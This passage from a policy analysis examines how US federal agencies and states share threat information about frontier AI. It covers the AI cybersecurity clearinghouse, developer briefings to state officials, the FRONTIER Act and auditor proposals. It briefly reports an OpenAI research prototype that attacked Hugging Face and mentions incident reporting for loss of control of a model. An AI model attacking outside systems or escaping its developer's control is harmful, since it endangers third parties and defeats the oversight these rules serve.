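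The office could not use the details to penalize the developer for something lawful. A court's reading of the word "lawful" would determine whether the office could use them to prove a violation of the RAISE Act. The limit should not apply to an incident report that the developer files because state law requires it, since the federal act protects information shared under its own voluntary system. A regulator would therefore do better to get the facts directly from the company where the law allows. Opponents of state regulation can fairly reply that Congress created the limit to encourage sharing, and that a company might stop giving warnings if it expected a state to use them against it.

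### The clearinghouse and the proposed AI center

Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury Department the lead in creating an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". Its main job is to handle the large number of software flaws that AI models can now find. Without coordination, ten companies might scan the same program while nobody scans the software that runs a water plant. According to the Federal Register text, the clearinghouse would coordinate scanning, confirm reported flaws, and decide which to repair first. Treasury was to work with the NSA, CISA and the White House's national cyber director, in voluntary cooperation with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure.

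This moved some work away from CISA, which had been the center of federal efforts to identify and warn about exploitable flaws. State regulators are not among the clearinghouse's named partners. A state or city that runs a water system or a port could take part as an operator of critical infrastructure and learn which repairs were urgent. The information might also show indirectly what models can do. For example, a regulator would want to know if a new model found 400 serious flaws in hospital software in its first week, but the order does not give regulators a right to that information.

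The order allowed 30 days, until July 2, 2026, to form the clearinghouse. The security advisors met eight weeks after that deadline, and the National Governors Association's summary of the meeting covers frontier models and infrastructure but does not mention the clearinghouse. The clearinghouse may have been operating by then, but there is little public sign that it had become a regular source of information for the states.

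The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by Homeland Security, which would be closer to what a regulator would need. Like MS-ISAC, it would collect warnings from its participants and pass them on, but it would concentrate on threats involving AI. A bipartisan group of senators led by Schumer had suggested in 2024 that such a center might be appropriate, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research center.

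CSET wants better sharing because critical information about frontier capabilities is "siloed in private companies", while the government has intelligence about who might steal or misuse the models. It suggests that a federal body such as CAISI could receive sensitive reports from companies and testers and pass them to agencies equipped to use them. CSET discusses exchanges between companies and federal agencies, so a center built on this plan would not automatically inform a state.

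Neither Schumer nor Warner mentions the proposed center in his letter, although both were writing about how to help states prepare for AI-enabled attacks. This suggests that states could not yet get threat information through it in mid-2026. If Homeland Security creates the center, the choice of members will matter to state regulators. MS-ISAC's members are governments defending their own systems, and a center limited to AI companies and critical infrastructure would leave out the officials who enforce state AI laws.

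### Briefings from Anthropic and OpenAI

In the spring of 2026, state officials also contacted AI developers directly. Fourteen states led by New York wrote to AI companies on May 4 to ask for a larger role in how the companies developed and released their models. Axios' *AI hacking era could hit hardest at state and local level* reported that senior state security officials had written to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google asking to join projects that test new models' hacking abilities.

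Anthropic told Axios that it had briefed officials from both parties, representing most states and the District of Columbia, on supporting their cybersecurity work. It held a series of these briefings in May that drew more than 100 senior public-sector technology officials, according to Jenkins (2026). OpenAI briefed some state and local officials on its models for cybersecurity. It also let state and local governments join its program that gives vetted defenders access to such models.

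These briefings could reach more people than a classified one, and sooner, because no federal agency had to sponsor anyone for a security clearance. Officials could also discuss what they heard with their colleagues unless they had promised the company not to. But the invitations went mainly to officials who run and protect government computers. The published accounts do not mention anyone from the offices that enforce the frontier AI laws, or any discussion of biological weapons or the theft of model weights.

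Many states would also struggle to act on what they learned. In a survey released in April, 47 percent of state information security chiefs lacked confidence that they could fend off AI-enabled attacks. Axios reported that some state and local bodies were in no hurry to get the new models because they had too few staff to fix the flaws the models would find.

### Relying on the companies for information about risk

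Regulators routinely depend on the companies they regulate for information. A bank knows more about its loans than its supervisor does, and an AI developer usually knows more about a new model than any government does. A state official who waited for CISA to explain Mythos might have received a secondhand version of Anthropic's briefing.

But the companies have reasons to influence how officials see the risk, some to overstate it and others to understate it. Anthropic was releasing a security product to all its customers around the time of its briefings, and several of the attending governments already used it. A frightening account of AI hacking could help sell the product. OpenAI wants Congress to preempt the states, and might want to persuade state officials that the hardest problems should be left to the federal government. Any developer facing new duties has reason to play down the danger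 from its own model. A regulator therefore cannot correct for bias by always assuming that the true risk is lower, or higher, than the company says.

A state regulator can check some of what developers tell her. A British government institute's evaluation supported Anthropic's warning about Mythos, and the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed at a similar level. A competitor may be willing to point out what a developer has left out. A developer that lies about catastrophic risk in a briefing may also violate the state's ban on false statements, just as it would in a published document. It is much harder to catch a developer that says nothing false but talks only about the risks it has under control. If the regulator asks for the briefing in writing, she can at least compare it with the developer's safety framework and later incident reports.

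Outside checks are weakest for models that a company uses only internally. Nobody outside OpenAI could have tested the research prototype before it attacked Hugging Face. For such models, California has only the company's own summaries of its risk assessments.

The threat information that developers supply is harder to verify. Jenkins recounts that Anthropic reported a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool in September 2025 to target technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and governments. Any state official could read Anthropic's report, which covered much of what an intelligence briefing would, including the attackers' probable identity and their targets. A regulator with a technical adviser could examine the published description of the methods, but would probably still need federal help to check whether the group worked for the Chinese government.

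## Ways to divide the work between Washington and the states

State regulators can learn a good deal about AI models from developers and public warnings, but the federal government holds most of the evidence about attackers and decides who may see its classified tests. Some proposals to address this imbalance would move the work to Washington. Others would give states more information or have outside experts check the developers.

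| Arrangement | Main supporters | What it would add | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law displaces state rules on model development | The White House; Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, in exchange for federal rules | A regulator that can lawfully read intelligence | Any federal rule, unless Congress writes one |
| Federal testing beside state disclosure laws | OpenAI, until Congress acts | Tests that use classified data | A duty to tell the states the results |
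| Cleared state liaisons or a joint body | Neither of the Obernolte-Trahan texts includes one | State knowledge of the classified thresholds | Freedom to cite that knowledge in a rule |
| Publication of the federal framework or summaries | Protect Democracy and State Senator Becker; the Federation of American Scientists, for some criteria | Federal procedures that anyone can read | Intelligence about attackers |
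| Independent auditors and experts | Illinois; Obernolte and Trahan | Skilled checks on companies | Threat information, unless the auditors have clearances |

### When federal control makes sense

Fu and Phillips-Robins write that Congress has usually taken over the regulation of new technologies for one of three reasons: to prevent conflicting state laws from dividing a national industry, to stop one state from setting policy for everyone else, or to use federal expertise, especially on national security. In September 2025, they did not think the first two were pressing yet for AI. New York and Illinois have since followed California's template, so conflict between the state laws is still limited. The best remaining reason for federal control is therefore expertise, which includes the ability to use intelligence.

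Congress has seldom displaced state laws on a new technology without replacing them. In the late 1980s, food manufacturers faced varying state bills on nutrition labels and asked for a national standard. Congress wrote strict rules and let the states enforce them but not change them. A similar arrangement could suit AI. A federal official who had read the classified intelligence could decide how well companies must protect their model weights, and a state attorney general without a clearance could sue a company that didn't meet that standard.

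Bullock (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, argued in *AI Federalism* that Congress should displace state laws only to the extent that it adopts a federal policy on the same subject. Even for nuclear power, many state laws survived, although courts read the Atomic Energy Act as overriding state rules on building and operating plants and state rules motivated by concern about radiation.

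Bullock thinks the federal government should ideally take the lead on frontier AI development, which is largely interstate commerce. But he wants Congress to settle the boundary between federal and state authority gradually, through narrow and temporary preemption. He suggests that even three years of preemption might be too long, because OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT three years before he wrote.

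By this standard, states' lack of access to classified intelligence is a good reason for federal control of rules whose strictness depends on the threat, such as a limit on which models a company may release. Ending a state's incident-reporting requirement on these grounds would make sense only if a federal requirement replaced it.

### Preemption without a federal rule

In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law aimed at AI for ten years, with no federal rules in their place. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

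President Trump did not need Congress's approval for his December 2025 executive order, which set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges that the Constitution or an existing federal law overrides it. EPIC, a privacy group that has contested every federal preemption effort since the order, says that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In its March 2026 framework, the White House recommended that Congress override these laws.

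The main objection to this approach is that removing a state law does not create a federal rule that uses the intelligence. If Congress had blocked SB 53 in 2025, the NSA would have known no more about foreign hackers, and developers would have had fewer duties. Bullock adds that lawmakers who have already preempted the states have less incentive to offer federal rules in exchange for preemption. There may also be a legal obstacle. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that, under Supreme Court precedent, Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private actors.

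Supporters of preemption can answer that a voluntary federal process may still be better informed than a binding state law. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA can try a model on secret tasks and judge the results against what it knows about foreign hackers, whereas California receives a safety framework that the company wrote. If the company repairs whatever the NSA finds, the public may be safer than under a state law that every company fully obeys. Companies also have good reason to cooperate after the June export controls on Anthropic's models.

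This is a persuasive argument for federal testing, but the federal government can run its tests without removing the state laws. SB 53 was already in force when the NSA received this work, and it allows redactions for national security and does not apply where it conflicts with a federal contract. An opponent of the state laws would have to show that they obstruct the federal process. A state ban on releasing a model might obstruct it, but a duty to publish a safety plan probably would not. The federal process is also voluntary for companies and leaves out open models.

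### The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would combine preemption with federal rules. Lawmakers circulate a discussion draft for comment before they introduce a bill.

The discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. States could still have enforced laws that apply to everyone and laws about how people use or deploy AI, and allowed ordinary lawsuits over harm.

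The draft would have overridden most state testing rules. Its definition of development, quoted in Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), includes evaluating before deployment whether a model meets "applicable safety or capability thresholds", so a state could not have required a developer to test a model's knowledge of virology before releasing it. The state might have tried to ban the sale of untested models instead, but Bullock expects that courts would have looked at what such a law did in practice. In an earlier case, the Supreme Court held that federal law overrode a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do.

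FPF expected the draft to affect the three state frontier AI laws most. In exchange, developers would have had similar federal duties, and large developers would have had to hire auditors licensed by CAISI. The draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. State attorneys general could have chosen to receive the incident and audit reports.

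Bullock called this the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written, because it would also have blocked stronger state laws for three years. He would have accepted simply replacing the three state laws with federal equivalents. His case for federal rules rests more on regulatory capacity than on access to classified information. He argues that the country may need serious regulation of AI within ten years, and possibly within two, and that an agency cannot build the necessary expertise in a few months.

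### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which they had developed as part of the same framework, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The act's preemption clause covers fewer subjects than the draft's but has no expiry date.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning the disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and evaluations, or incident reports. For example, a state could not order a developer to publish the results of a biological weapons test or to let university researchers test its model.

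The clause less clearly covers a state ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, because such a ban does not require disclosure, reporting or an audit. Another passage suggests that the sponsors did not want states to regulate releases either, and a court might find that a ban conflicted with the federal system. Still, the bill's text more clearly removes state disclosure, reporting and audit rules, which depend least on threat intelligence, than a release ban, which depends on it most.

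The bill would also give federal officials a way to act on intelligence. The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could generally last up to 45 days. A final order could last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it. The secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions where necessary, and could send secret details to congressional committees in a classified annex.

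The bill does not give state officials access to that annex. At a hearing on a provisional order, however, the secretary would have to show the developer all the information behind the order. A company's cleared lawyers might therefore see evidence that a state attorney general could not.

The Commerce Department would have to publish drafts of its ordinary regulations and invite comments. It would have some of the same trouble as New York's regulator in justifying a costly rule with secret evidence, although a federal court could more easily examine that evidence in private.

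In some ways, state attorneys general would learn more than they do now. Developers would have to report any unauthorized access to a model's weights and any loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified. Developers would have to report within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred, and attorneys general who opted in would receive the reports.

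States could also ask the Commerce Department to check whether a very large developer had redacted too much from an outside assessment of its safety practices. A federal official could read the redacted text and decide. That would help with national security redactions, which states often cannot check themselves.

But the bill would not help if the computing threshold were too high, because officials could raise it by regulation but not lower it. If intelligence showed that terrorists were using a small open model, Congress would have to change the law to cover that model.

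Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, thought the bill was better than the draft but still needed critical changes (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026). Some Republicans oppose preemption itself. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called it a "non-starter" during the debate over the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, Axios reported in *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

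The FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), and Congress had not enacted a federal standard by early December. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress begins in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and their victory could bring a federal standard, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). But any bill would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation, as *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, points out.

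### Federal testing beside state disclosure laws

OpenAI's plan would leave disclosure to the states for now and have the federal government test the most advanced models, mainly through CAISI. Under what Lehane calls "reverse federalism", states would pass matching laws on safety frameworks, incident reports and audits until these amounted to a national standard, which Congress could then adopt.

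Having CAISI keep testing models while states enforce their existing laws requires the least new legislation. It also suits the information each side has, because federal testers can use classified data and a state attorney general can compare a company's conduct with its published promises.

The plan's weakness is that it does not require the testers to tell the states anything. Suppose that CAISI finds a model giving useful instructions for altering a virus, and the developer's transparency report describes the biological risk as low. California's attorney general can penalize false statements but would not know about the test, and CAISI does not enforce California law. A short unclassified notice advising the attorney general to look again at the report would be enough to start an inquiry.

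CAISI's share of the testing is also uncertain now that the NSA has a key role. Lehane wants CAISI at the center but leaves its relationship with the other agencies for Congress to work out. If testing stays voluntary, a developer that expects a bad result can decline it.

### Cleared liaisons and a joint body

The NSA could also share its classified thresholds with a few state officials. California, New York and Illinois could each nominate two people for security clearances. The NSA would tell these six liaisons which models had crossed a threshold and, in general terms, why. A joint federal-state body could go further by letting them comment on the benchmark before the NSA adopted it.

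Neither the Great American AI Act draft, as Obernolte's office summarizes it, nor the FRONTIER Act provides for such liaisons, and Lehane's July plan does not mention them. The closest provision is the right of attorneys general to opt in to reports, but those reports come from companies and their auditors, not from intelligence agencies. Other fields have precedents. Election officials in most states have clearances, and state bank supervisors sit on the Financial Stability Oversight Council without a vote.

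Liaisons would close more of the information gap than any other arrangement that leaves the state laws in place. If the NSA told a liaison that one company's model was far better than rival models at hacking into power plants, she could question that company first.

A state liaison, like any cleared state official, could not cite the classified finding in a regulation and might lose her access. The threshold also covers only cyber capabilities. Leaks would become more likely if the arrangement spread, since two liaisons from every state would mean 100 people with access. A smaller program for states with frontier AI laws would reduce that risk, but other states would have to rely on unclassified warnings.

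### Publishing the framework

Publication would help every state at once, and state officials wouldn't need clearances. Protect Democracy and Becker want the framework's unclassified rules published, which would let states fit their own procedures to the federal ones.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to covered models. The criteria would be based on the function an organization performs. A hospital network might qualify, for instance, because it runs emergency services and can keep the model secure. State officials could then see whether hospitals and utilities in their states were eligible.

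The government could also publish a short summary after each review, explaining, for example, that a model had crossed the threshold because it could break into industrial control systems without human help. Both state regulators and foreign governments would read the summary, so the NSA might reasonably wait to publish it until utilities had repaired the flaws the model could exploit.

Such a summary would still leave out threat information. States also cannot order the administration to publish a summary, and the administration has refused to release even the framework.

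### Auditors and outside experts

Auditors can give a state some of the expertise it lacks, but they must be independent of the companies they check. In Illinois, the developer will choose and pay its auditor. Bullock fears that auditors will compete for business by being lenient, and notes that the Illinois law gives the state no explicit power to write rules that would prevent this. Both Obernolte-Trahan texts would have the federal government license auditors and revoke the licenses of those that lost their independence. Virginia enacted a law in 2026 to study how a similar system might work, according to FPF.

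Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed assessors would report at least every six months on whether the largest developers' precautions were adequate. The requirement would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The assessors would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each.

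An assessor with full access to a company could test its model and safeguards but would not learn how many people intended to misuse the model. The bill does not require assessors to have clearances or direct any agency to brief them, so private experts would have to make the same judgment that opponents say states lack the threat information to make.

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centers, which universities and nonprofits run for the government, to assess the standards that the NSA uses to evaluate models. Centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute would be better placed to see classified information because they have secure buildings and experience with the agencies involved. They also do not depend on AI developers for money. Federal officials would still make the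 final decision about each model.

This would add time and cost, and the centers might hesitate to contradict the government that funds them. But they could catch a mistake in the benchmark without making its tasks public. If they could also publish an unclassified conclusion about whether the benchmark was sound, a state regulator who later learned that a model was "covered" would have some basis for deciding how seriously to take that label.
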